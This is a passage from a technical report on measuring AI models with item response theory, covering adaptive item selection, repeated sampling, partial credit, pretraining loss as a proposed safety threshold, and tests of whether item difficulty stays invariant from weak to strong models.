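| Fluctuation between checkpoints (lower is better) | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
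| Rank correlation of score with training progress (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

The first row measures validity, and most of the improvement there comes from using ability estimates. Most of the reduction in fluctuation comes from adaptive selection. The last row measures saturation, because a model's score on a saturated benchmark stops rising as training continues. In the final 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level, while its ability estimate from 500 adaptively selected items kept rising.

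Adaptive selection also avoided most faulty items, since they tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set. The paper fitted a separate scale for each benchmark after a single scale for all six gave worse results, so its gains come from measuring models better within a benchmark, not from linking benchmarks.

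Item choice matters even more for comparing leading models, because most items in older benchmarks are too easy for all of them. Zhou and colleagues analyzed 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. Even the harder benchmarks contained many items with difficulties as low as 1.0, on a scale where the strongest models had abilities above 3.0.

They then used Kendall's τ to compare rankings from these items with a ranking from two public "arenas", where people vote on which model's answer is better. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. It was 0.64 when the comparison included weak models and 0.24 among the strong ones. For the strong models, a random 1,000 items also gave 0.24, but the 1,000 items with the most Fisher information gave 0.90. These values imply that there were seven strong models, which form 21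 pairs. The full set of items matched the arenas on the order of 13 pairs, and the selected items matched them on 20.

Choosing the 1,000 most discriminating items instead gave the strong models almost identical scores. Those items sharply separate weak models from strong ones, but at an ability level well below that of the strong models.

The agreement would probably be lower than 0.90 for new models. Zhou and colleagues estimated four values per item from only 12 models, and the models in the final ranking were among those 12. People's votes reflect style as well as ability.

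Adaptive testing can't help if the item bank, the stock of calibrated items, has no items at the model's level. Suppose a bank has 1,000 Rasch items with difficulties spread evenly from −4 to 4, and a model answers 50 of them. The table gives the standard error of the model's ability estimate, assuming the test quickly reaches the items closest to the model's level.

| Ability θ | 50 random items | 50 best items in the bank | 50 items at the model's level |
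|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 1.84 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

At an ability of 4, adaptive selection gives the same precision as a test written for the model. At 7, it is much better than random selection, but the hardest items in the bank are still 3 logits too easy.

*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) also shows, through simulations, that a large question bank is important. With a bank of 5,236 questions from the safety benchmark AIR-Bench, an adaptive test needed 31 questions to reach a reliability of 95%, meaning that error made up 5% of the variation in ability estimates. With a much smaller bank, the test did not reach that level. Across all the paper's datasets, adaptive testing needed 53% fewer questions on average than random selection. However, most of the simulated models were near the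 middle of the scale, so this average is weak evidence for the saving at the ends.

A bank can also contain suitable items that the test can't identify. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* points out that items no calibration model solved all get effectively the same maximum difficulty. A new model stronger than all the calibration models soon reaches these items, and the test can't select the ones closest to the model's level. The paper recommends regular recalibration with newer models.

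### Predicting the difficulty of new items

When the bank runs out of hard items, someone has to write harder ones, and calibrating them normally requires answers from many models. Truong and colleagues tried to predict difficulty from the text of the question instead. A language model turns each question into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula turns that list into a difficulty. They chose the formula's weights so that the predicted difficulties, used in the Rasch curve, best fitted the answers of 172 models to questions from 22 datasets. The predicted difficulties fitted these answers about as well as difficulties from ordinary calibration.

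They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. It writes 64 candidates, and the method keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. On test requests, the predicted difficulty differed from the target by 0.15 on average. Because this difficulty is only a prediction, the result doesn't show how hard the questions are for models.

In a separate check, Truong and colleagues gave 35 models the original AIR-Bench questions and two sets of 1,000 generated ones. For the eight models kept out of the calibration, abilities estimated from the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with those estimated from the original ones. This is encouraging, but it rests on few models and doesn't test whether individual questions have the intended difficulty.

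A predicted difficulty is an extrapolation for any item that no model has solved. Truong and colleagues removed every question that all the models got right or all got wrong, so their formula was never fitted to an unsolved item, though it would still predict a difficulty for one.

Questions with similar wording can also differ greatly in difficulty. Finding positive whole numbers for which x² + y² = z² is a school exercise. Proving that no such numbers exist when the exponent is larger than 2 is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Truong and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that a question is hard for a model when it is unlike the text in the model's training data. That could be true of questions about obscure facts, but it seems less likely for problems that are hard because the solution is long.

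If the formula rates every new hard item 1 logit too easy, a model tested only on those items gets an ability estimate 1 logit too low, no matter how many of them it answers. Predicted difficulties are therefore safest as starting values that evaluators revise once models have answered the items.

### Repeated sampling

A model that fails an item once might still solve it in one attempt out of a thousand. Evaluators can detect such low success rates by running the model many times with its randomness switched on. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is:

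1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model's success rate on an item is 1 in 1,000, it takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000, attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. The next table shows the lowest success rate that a given number of attempts would detect with 95% probability, and how far below the item's difficulty the model's ability would be on the Rasch curve at that rate.

| Attempts | Lowest detectable success rate | Distance below the item (logits) |
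|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 8.1 |

Every additional 2.3 logits of difficulty takes ten times as many attempts. Making 3,000 attempts at each of FrontierMath Tier 4's 43 problems would take 129,000 runs per model. One success gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. Evaluators need ten successes to reduce the standard error to about 0.3 logits, which takes about 10,000 attempts at a success rate of 1 in 1,000.

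Hu and colleagues introduced an early version of this method, PassUntil, in 2023. They sampled answers until one passed and estimated the success rate from the number of attempts. This let them measure improvement in small models whose ordinary scores were close to zero.

Measuring very low success rates by repeated sampling requires an automatic grader that almost never accepts a wrong answer. If the grader accepts 1 wrong answer in 1,000, a model that can never solve the item appears to succeed 1 time in 1,000, and a model whose true success rate is 1 in 1,000 appears to succeed about twice as often as it does. Multiple-choice items are unsuitable because random guesses succeed far more often than that. Repeated sampling can also reveal rare failures at the ceiling, but the grader must then almost never reject a right answer.

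Evaluators also have to record the success rate per attempt, not whether the model ever succeeded. A model that solves an item in 1 of every 1,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Treating this 63% as the success rate per attempt would raise the model's estimated ability by 7.4 logits.

Repeated attempts by one model don't calibrate an item for other models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that repeated queries can reduce noise but do not create more independent test-takers. Ten thousand attempts can show precisely how one model's ability compares with one item's difficulty, but not whether the item would be equally hard for another model or whether the first model would do as well on similar items.

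### Partial credit and answer probabilities

Partial credit can separate models that never finish a task. Suppose a benchmark has 43 tasks, each with five steps that a model must complete in order. A weaker model has a 30% chance of completing each step it reaches, and a stronger model has a 50% chance. They complete whole tasks only 0.2% and 3.1% of the time, so there is a 23% chance that neither completes any of the 43. But they complete an average of 0.43 and 0.97 steps per task. If the score counts completed steps, the expected gap between the models is 2.4 times its standard error, compared with about 1.0 times if it counts only completed tasks.

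Partial credit requires a marking scheme and more careful grading. It also assumes that the early steps draw on the same ability as the whole task. A model might be good at setting up a proof but unable to find the key idea, in which case partial credit would overestimate its chance of completing a proof. The analyst also cannot treat the steps as separate items, because a model that fails one step never reaches the next.

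For multiple-choice questions, evaluators can sometimes record the probability that a model assigns to the correct option. Takayama and Shimizu fit these probabilities and ordinary right-or-wrong answers together with a two-parameter curve. If q is the probability of the correct option and P is the value that the curve predicts, each answer adds this term to the quantity that the fit maximizes:

q ln P + (1 − q) ln(1 − P)

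When q is 1 or 0, this is the ordinary log-likelihood of a right or wrong answer. Values of q between 0 and 1 can show differences between models that aren't visible from their chosen options. For example, two models that assign probabilities of 60% and 95% to the correct option on every question both score 100% if they always choose the most likely option, but their probabilities are 2.5 logits apart.

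Takayama and Shimizu's simulations compared ways of adding to a group of 100 models whose answers were scored right or wrong. Adding 50 models with probability scores improved item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models scored right or wrong. The simulations assumed that both kinds of score have the same expected value and that probabilities are less noisy. Even then, adding a few models scored right or wrong to a group with probability scores made the item estimates less precise, because the fit gave the noisier scores equal weight.

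Real data did not satisfy the assumption of equal expected values. Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU probabilities from the Open LLM Leaderboard with right-or-wrong results from HELM, a Stanford evaluation project. For the 22 models in both sources, the right-or-wrong results tended to give higher ability estimates. When they converted the probabilities into right-or-wrong answers by taking each model's most likely option, the average accuracies from the two sources were much closer. Much of the difference therefore seems to come from the type of response, although the two sources also used different prompts. Putting both types on one scale without a correction would favor models scored as right or wrong.

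Probabilities also helped little on the hardest subjects. The fitted discrimination was zero for 121 of 270 items in high school mathematics and 58 of 100 in college mathematics, compared with only 5 of 193 in high school government and politics. Zero discrimination means that more able models were no more likely to give the correct answer. The leaderboard recorded probabilities for answers given without any reasoning, so the models were probably close to guessing on many mathematics questions.

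Probabilities for the answer options are unavailable for some of the strongest models. Developers may not release them, and a model that reasons before it answers has no direct probability for the final option until it has finished reasoning.

For models at the floor, a rising probability for the correct option only loosely predicts later success, because a model's choice also depends on the probabilities of the other options. A model that gives the correct option 30% will choose it if the others get 25%, 25% and 20%, but not if one of them gets 60%. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to predict the accuracy of two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on eight tasks. The predictions were within 2 percentage points on four tasks, but the average error on the other four was 6.9 points. Scores on those four tasks also varied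 a lot between neighboring checkpoints, which limits how accurate any prediction could be. Gradual measures can therefore give some warning of improvement, but they work better for some tasks than for others.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss extends the use of probabilities to ordinary text. Developers take text that was not in the training data and record the probability the model gives to each next token, a word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so lower is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, its loss would be ln 2, or 0.69. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, or 2 in this example. Text contains both easy and hard tokens, so loss can distinguish among weak models and among strong models without a new set of items.

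In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for using loss to compare developers' models and to set shared safety standards. He proposes that developers agree on levels of loss they will not pass until they can better understand and monitor their models. According to a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he favors loss because it describes a wide range of capabilities with one number, saturates less easily than benchmarks, and may give early warning of capabilities nobody has tested yet. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards successful answers and actions.

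杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the loss levels at which Pachocki reports new capabilities. Fluent conversation came at about 0.99 with GPT-3.5, and effective step-by-step reasoning at about 0.91 with GPT-4. Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics came below 0.8. Between 0.68 and 0.70, Pachocki expects further capabilities that current tests can't measure.

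These levels describe what OpenAI found afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. In research on earlier models, Du et al. (2024) concluded that extrapolating from models with higher loss can't predict every ability of models with lower loss. A falling loss may therefore show that models at the floor of a benchmark are improving without showing when they will start to solve its items.

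In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replies that loss is an excellent research tool but has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important one for measurement is that it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compares loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 机器之心 gives these figures from his article:

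| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss could block GPT-4.5 and allow the more capable o3. The same happens among Anthropic's newer models. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238 and an AECI of 175.8, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher loss (0.243) and a higher AECI (177.4).

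The AECI scores are an imperfect standard for this comparison because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public one. That difference can't explain the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, since both are OpenAI models. Mowshowitz also points out that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-5, released between the two, scores 24 points above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's public index.

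According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in ECI. A formula for converting loss into ability would therefore have missed most of the progress up to late 2025 and then probably overstated the progress in 2026.

Loss also has a lower limit, called the entropy of the text, because even a perfect model can't predict every next word. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows this limit and that small reductions near it could go with large gains in intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November has 0.732. That difference would be 26% of the avoidable loss if the limit were 0.65, but only 6% if it were 0.30. As with the upper asymptote of a response curve, an unknown limit makes it hard to interpret differences between the strongest models.

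A formal limit on loss would give developers a reason to make the measured loss look worse. Kaplan argues that they could do this at almost no cost, for example by changing how they end pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss. Making a model look weaker on a capability index would require selling a worse product or misreporting its results.

Comparing models from different developers is even harder, because each developer uses its own test text and its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Claude's 0.279 and GPT-4o's 0.904 therefore don't show which model predicts text better. OpenAI may also have changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as Mowshowitz notes. Measuring loss per character on one shared text would correct for the different tokenizers, but every developer would still have to keep that text out of its training data.

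## Does an item keep its difficulty from weak models to strong ones?

Linking, adaptive testing and predicted difficulties all place a new model on the scale using difficulties that come from other models' answers. This works only if an item is as difficult for the new model as it was for the earlier ones. That assumption is reasonable for models of one generation with similar training, but much less obvious on a scale that runs from GPT-2 to today's leading models.

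### Invariance and differential item functioning

An item is invariant if one response curve, with a single difficulty and discrimination, describes it for every group of models. A model's chance of success on the item then depends on its ability and not on its group. Weak and strong models give the same estimates of the item's difficulty and discrimination, apart from sampling error and the choice of zero and unit for the ability scale.

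Invariance is a property of a statistical model that fits the data, although introductions to item response theory often present it as a benefit of the method. Fitting a curve does not create it. If an item has a difficulty of 1 for half the AI models and 3 for the other half, the software still reports a single difficulty somewhere in between. *Position* (2025), which objects to giving AI systems tests designed for people, treats invariance as a necessary condition for comparing two populations. Without it, either the test is flawed or the thing it measures differs between the populations.

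Differential item functioning (DIF) is a difference in success on an item between groups of equal ability. The Mantel-Haenszel test compares only models of similar ability, so that a group's lower overall ability isn't mistaken for DIF. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of an AI safety benchmark, sorts models into three ability bands and compares the groups' odds of passing each item within each band. It also simulates 5,000 sets of answers without DIF to find out how large a difference chance alone could produce.

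The next table gives an invented example with two bands, 100 older models and 100 newer ones.

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1, lower band | 24 of 80 (30%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Item 1, upper band | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Item 1, all models | 40% | 70% |
| Item 2, lower band | 24 of 80 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Item 2, upper band | 16 of 20 (80%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
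| Item 2, all models | 40% | 82% |

The newer models do better on both items. On item 1 this is only because more of them are in the upper band, so there is no DIF. On item 2 their odds of success are about 2.3 times as high as those of older models in the same band, which makes the item about 0.8 logits easier for them.

This test needs bands that contain models from both groups. It can't compare very weak models with very strong ones, because no band contains both.

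### The split-calibration test

A more direct test of invariance calibrates the same items twice:

1. Divide the models into a weak group and a strong group, and fit the response curve to each group separately.
2. Link the two sets of difficulties. With the Rasch curve this means adding one constant to all the difficulties from the strong group.
3. Plot the difficulties from one group against those from the other. If the items are invariant, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling error.
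4. Divide each item's distance from the diagonal by the standard error of the difference. Ratios above about 2 are suspicious, though about 50 of 1,000 invariant items would exceed that by chance.
5. Leave out the items that are clearly off the diagonal, link again with the rest, and repeat.

Step 5 matters because bad items distort the link. Suppose five items have difficulties of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the weak group, and −5, −4, −3, −2 and −3 for the strong group. The first four items differ by 4 logits between the groups, and the last by 6. If we link on the average of all five, we add 4.4 to the strong group's difficulties, which makes the four good items look 0.4 logits harder for strong models and the bad one only 1.6 logits easier. If we link on the first four, we add 4, so the good items have the same difficulty in both groups and the bad one is 2 logits easier for strong models.

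The test cannot detect a shift that all the items share. If every item leaks into the strong models' training data and becomes 1 logit easier for them, the linking constant absorbs the change. All the points stay on the diagonal, and the strong models' abilities are overestimated by 1 logit. Shifts that vary randomly from item to item are easy to see but do less harm, because they largely cancel. If each of 100 common items shifts independently up or down by about 1 logit, the link moves by only about 0.1 logits.

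The test is also weakest when the gap in ability is widest, which is when it matters most. Few items are informative for both groups, and the best are those whose difficulty is halfway between the two groups' abilities. The following table assumes 30 weak models that share one known ability and 30 strong models that share another, and shows how well they measure an item of that halfway difficulty.

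| Gap between groups (logits) | Success rates on the item | Chance that both groups have right and wrong answers | Smallest statistically significant shift (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27% and 73% | almost 100% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 12% and 88% | 96% | 1.6 |
| 6 | 5% and 95% | 59% | 2.4 |
| 8 | 2% and 98% | 18% | 3.8 |

With a gap of 8 logits, most of these items have no finite difficulty estimate in at least one group, and the rest would have to shift by almost 4 logits before we could detect it. The remaining estimates can also be misleading. If one of 30 models with an ability of 0 solves an item, its estimated difficulty is 3.4, the highest finite estimate possible. An item with a true difficulty of 5 that one of these models happens to solve will therefore seem harder when strong models take it, even though its difficulty hasn't changed. Comparing neighboring generations instead of the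 weakest and strongest models avoids much of this, but small shifts in the same direction can then add up unnoticed.

### What the published comparisons found

Few studies have run this test on AI models. It requires each model's answer to each item, and many evaluators publish only total scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should have to publish the answers.

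*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) has the closest published example, in an appendix. The paper calibrated MMLU's 14,042 items on 1,000 open-weight models. It then recalibrated them separately on 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama-2, and 606 later ones, such as Llama-3 and Qwen2, to check whether contamination (test items in the training data) had affected the results. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.83. Estimation error alone would have limited the correlation to 0.97.

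After correcting for that limit, the correlation is 0.86, so the generations share about three quarters of the real variation in difficulty. If the difficulties are equally spread out in both generations, the typical item moved by about 1.2 units, more than the standard deviation of the models' abilities (1.03). That overstates the practical effect, because the difficulties run from −5 to 7 and the abilities only from −2 to 3. Many items are far from every model's ability, so shifting them changes few predictions. The result is still evidence against strict invariance, even between models only a year or two apart.

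Two other checks gave better results but were less demanding. *RIDE* (2025) added two weaker models to a calibration of 2,000 items on 35 models. The order of difficulty barely changed (Kendall's τ 0.997), but there was little room for change because 35 of the 37 models were the same. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fitted the Rasch curve to six benchmarks, each with answers from 4,354 to 5,870 models. It then sorted each benchmark's items into ten groups by difficulty and tested Qwen3 models, which had not been part of the calibration. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest. The broad order of difficulty therefore carried over to newer models, but an average over a tenth of a benchmark can hide large shifts in single items.

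There is more evidence on DIF between model families. Paquin and Jain compared three families with Llama models of similar ability and found moderate or large DIF on 30% of MMLU items for Yi, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) studied five families on five benchmarks, first removing differences in ability with a fit that allowed for many separate abilities. The families' remaining advantages on particular items had correlations of 0.31 to 0.59 between two separate sets of models, so they were not just noise.

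Zheng and Yang then rescored the models on the half of the items with the least DIF. The overall rankings barely changed (rank correlation 0.90 to 0.95). But on four of the benchmarks, 31% to 47% of close pairs (models from different families within one percentage point of each other) swapped order, compared with 11% to 25% on random sets of items of the same size and mix. No family gained on every benchmark, and two language models that reviewed the high-DIF items found no topic or format that distinguished those items. DIF between families seems to be common but to have little effect on comparisons between models whose scores are far apart.

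*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* tested the same set of about 100 models on translations of a school mathematics test in 11 languages and of MMLU questions in seven. To measure DIF against English, it linked each language to English through the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least, then tested the other items for shifts in difficulty. On average, 48% of the mathematics items and 32% of the MMLU items had shifted significantly, and the mean shifts were 1.14 and 1.50 logits. With 100 models, sampling error would produce a mean shift of only about 0.2 to 0.4 logits, so most of the measured shift is real.

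Difficulty was still the most stable of the item values. Its agreement between languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 on the mathematics test with the Rasch curve. With the three-parameter curve, agreement was 0.41 for guessing and 0.18 for discrimination. The low agreement for discrimination is a reason to be cautious about carrying discriminations from one group of models to another. But all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and stronger models may handle translation better.

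### What can shift an item's difficulty

Contamination is the most obvious cause. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* points out that developers have an incentive to let it happen, because their market value depends partly on their leaderboard positions. It can also happen by accident. Contamination raises the scores of the affected models and also distorts the calibration. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0, all the calibration models have an ability of 0 according to their other answers, and half of them have memorized this item. The success rate is 75% instead of 50%, so the item's estimated difficulty is −1.1. If a new model takes a test made up of such items without having seen them, its ability estimate will be 1.1 logits too low.

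The split-calibration test can detect a leak only if some of the common items stayed private, so the best protection is to link the scales through items that developers have never been able to see.

Training can shift item difficulties without any leak. Kordi and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one difficulty group at a time and tested it on the others. It usually improved most on items close in difficulty to those it had trained on. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest items made the model worse at the easy ones. A rise in ability alone would have improved its chances on every item.

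Step-by-step reasoning may do something similar on a larger scale. Paquin and Jain cite a finding by Wang et al. (2024) that asking models to reason before answering has little effect on MMLU scores but raises scores a lot on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. If reasoning makes mathematics items 2 logits easier and leaves factual questions unchanged, both kinds can't stay on the diagonal. A single ability may also be too little to describe such models. Tools have the same effect as reasoning. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a model working unaided and trivial for one that can run code, so an item's difficulty applies only to a particular set-up.

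On some items, stronger models do worse than weaker ones. To find such items, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, asked six models each question 20 times and ranked the models by their overall score on the benchmark. Their method flags an item if its success rate falls from weaker to stronger models by more than chance would explain, at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. They did this for two families of models and for a mixed set.

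| Benchmark | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA (short factual questions) | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA (short factual questions) | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8% | 4% | 7% |

The rates for MATH are close to the false-alarm rate, so its items behave much as the response curve requires. In two of the three sets, more than half of GPQA's items do not, possibly because small models score near chance on GPQA and may consistently choose a wrong or right option for reasons unrelated to science. When Hu and colleagues inspected one flagged item from each benchmark, they found duplicate options, wrong reference answers and an error in their own processing of MATH.

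These percentages don't estimate how many items would be off the diagonal in a split calibration. Twenty answers measure one model's success rate on an item fairly well, but six models are very few. A chance gap in one strong model's knowledge can be enough to get an item flagged. With only three of the six Qwen3 models (the weakest, the strongest and one other), the method made the same decision as with all six on 66% to 95% of items, depending on the benchmark and the third model.

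A floor effect can also look like a failure of invariance. Paquin and Jain measured how much each model's accuracy on science and mathematics items fell as the items required longer chains of reasoning. The drop was much steeper for stronger models (correlation −0.77 between slope and ability). But answers simulated with no such effect, using curves with a 25% guessing floor, gave a correlation of −0.90, because a model already near 25% has little accuracy to lose. Once Paquin and Jain built the floor into the response curve, only a small effect remained. An increase of one standard deviation in reasoning depth lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.09 more for a model one unit higher in ability.

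### Which models count as the test-takers

The models in a calibration are not a random sample, and many are variants of one another. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models include only 869 distinct ones, which come from 50 combinations of model family and size.

Related models tend to make the same mistakes, so each adds less information than an unrelated model would. Suppose 1,000 models of similar ability form 50 groups of 20 relatives. The variance of an item's estimated difficulty is then 1 + 19r times what it would be with 1,000 unrelated models, where r is the correlation between relatives' answers to the item after allowing for ability.

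| Correlation between relatives (r) | Equivalent number of independent models | True standard error, as a multiple of the usual one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 345 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 149 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 50 | 4.5 |

Paquin and Jain's own results give some reason to doubt their view that this redundancy is harmless for item difficulties when there are so many models. When they split the 1,000 models at random, the difficulties from the two halves had a correlation of 0.99. A random split puts related models in both halves, so this shows only that the difficulties are stable for new samples from the same families. Splitting by generation reduced the correlation to 0.83, which is a better guide to how stable the difficulties would be for new families.

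Zheng and Yang dealt with related models more strictly. They used at most five models per family from each owner (the account that published them) and put all of an owner's models in the same half of the data. For the rankings, they kept one model per owner and family, which left 204 to 673 of the original 1,823 to 5,000 models, depending on the benchmark. But different owners often start from the same base model, so the halves are not fully independent.

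Dividing the models into weak and strong groups also makes calibration harder, because each group is smaller and more uniform. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four fitting methods under 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable item values and rankings when there were few models or when abilities were skewed or clustered.

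The available models also change every few months. Paquin and Jain took their models' answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which covers open-weight models, as did Kordi and colleagues. Their calibrations therefore provide little evidence about how items behave for the strongest models of late 2026.

### Human difficulty as an outside standard

If difficulty for humans matched difficulty for AI models, evaluators could place items on the scale without relying on any particular set of models. Kordi and colleagues compared their Rasch difficulties with school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and the length of questions and answers. Most of the correlations were close to zero. Answer length had the highest, 0.56 in MATH, but its correlation in MMLU-Pro was −0.28. The number of steps had the next highest, 0.49 in GSM8K, but its correlation in MATH was −0.08.

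Some of these measures are crude, and measured human solving times do better. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used 50 problems from a website where people combine mathematics and programming to find a numerical answer. For each problem they took the average of the five fastest human times, and for each of 25 model configurations the number of tokens it generated per correct answer. They then fitted this relation:

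tokens per correct answer = constant × (human time)ᵏ

The value of k was below 1 for 20 of the 25 configurations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had suggested that difficulty grows faster for machines than for people, which would make k greater than 1. For GPT-5.4 at its xhigh reasoning setting, k was 0.64, so a problem that takes people ten times as long takes the model about 4.4 times as many tokens. All five values above 1 came from models running inside a larger problem-solving program, and most of those values were based on very few problems.

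Human time explained about half of the variation in GPT-5.4's token use (on a logarithmic scale). It can therefore give a rough first guess at a new item's difficulty, but it can't replace calibration. The exponent relating token use to human time also differed between models, from 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 0.81 for GPT-5.2, so human time does not translate into the same difficulty for every model.

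The human times are rough too, because they are measured from when the website publishes a problem, not from when someone starts working on it. More importantly, Holmes and Schmitt left out problems that a model solved less than half the time, which are where an outside standard would be most useful. When they lowered the threshold to a quarter, the exponent for GPT-5.4 rose from 0.64 to 0.75. Part of the rise may be noise from problems with few successes, but it could also mean that costs grow faster on the hardest problems.

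## One ability or several: what the scale measures at its two ends

Differential item functioning can arise when an item depends on a skill that two groups of models have in different amounts. The response curves used so far can't represent this, because they describe each model by a single number, θ.

### One ability and local independence

A test is unidimensional if one ability accounts for every systematic difference in how test-takers answer it. Among models with the same θ, the answer to one item then gives no information about the answer to another, a property called local independence. The usual fitting method multiplies the probabilities of separate answers, which is valid only if this property holds. *Exploring the Robustness of a Unidimensional Item Response Theory Model* notes that few tests are truly unidimensional. Ignoring the extra dimensions can distort the estimates and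 make a test seem more reliable than it is.

Suppose half of a group of models are good at code and the other half are good at images, and every item has a difficulty of 1. The coders have an ability of 2 on code items and 0 on image items, so they solve 73% of the code items and 27% of the image items. The other models do the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both items, every model has an expected score of 50% and so the same θ. But local independence fails, because a model that solves one code item is probably a coder, so its chance of solving another code item is 61%, while its chance of solving an image item is only 39%.

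How models rank on a single scale then depends on the mix of items. The next table compares one of the coders with an all-rounder whose ability is 1 on both kinds of item.

| Test | Coder's score | All-rounder's score | Coder's θ | All-rounder's θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 code items, 20 image items | 64% | 50% | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| 50 code items, 50 image items | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 code items, 80 image items | 36% | 50% | 0.43 | 1.00 |

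Adding more items in the same proportions makes each estimate more precise but doesn't settle which model is better.

Correlated benchmark scores are much weaker evidence of a single ability than they seem, because two separate skills can rise together if developers work on both. Suppose a model's code and image abilities each consist of its general progress plus a specialty, and the two specialties are unrelated. Among models of very different ages, progress might have a standard deviation of 3 logits and each specialty 1, which gives a correlation of 0.90. Among models of one generation, the specialties might vary just as much but progress might have a standard deviation of only 0.5 logits, and the correlation falls to 0.20.

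### A scale that changes subject

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on commonsense and reading questions at its low end, because the weakest models score near zero on anything much harder. At its high end it relies on research mathematics and long software tasks, because the strongest models get most other things right. School testing has a similar problem, because a vertical scale treats counting and addition in early grades and algebra and geometry in later grades as one subject, mathematics. *The use of unidimensional parameter estimates of multidimensional items in adaptive testing* cites research from 1986 suggesting that the mix of abilities behind a single scale changes from one part of the scale to another.

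A chain of linked tests may therefore join different abilities. In the earlier linking example, the easy, middle and hard tests had difficulties of 0, 2 and 4. Suppose the easy test measures only reading, the hard test only problem-solving, and the middle test the average of the two. Three strong models with different mixes of the two abilities could all score 88% on the middle test, which would give each an ability of 4.

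| Strong model | Reading | Problem-solving | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 | 4 | 98% | 88% | 50% |
| Better at problem-solving | 2 | 6 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Better at reading | 6 | 2 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% |

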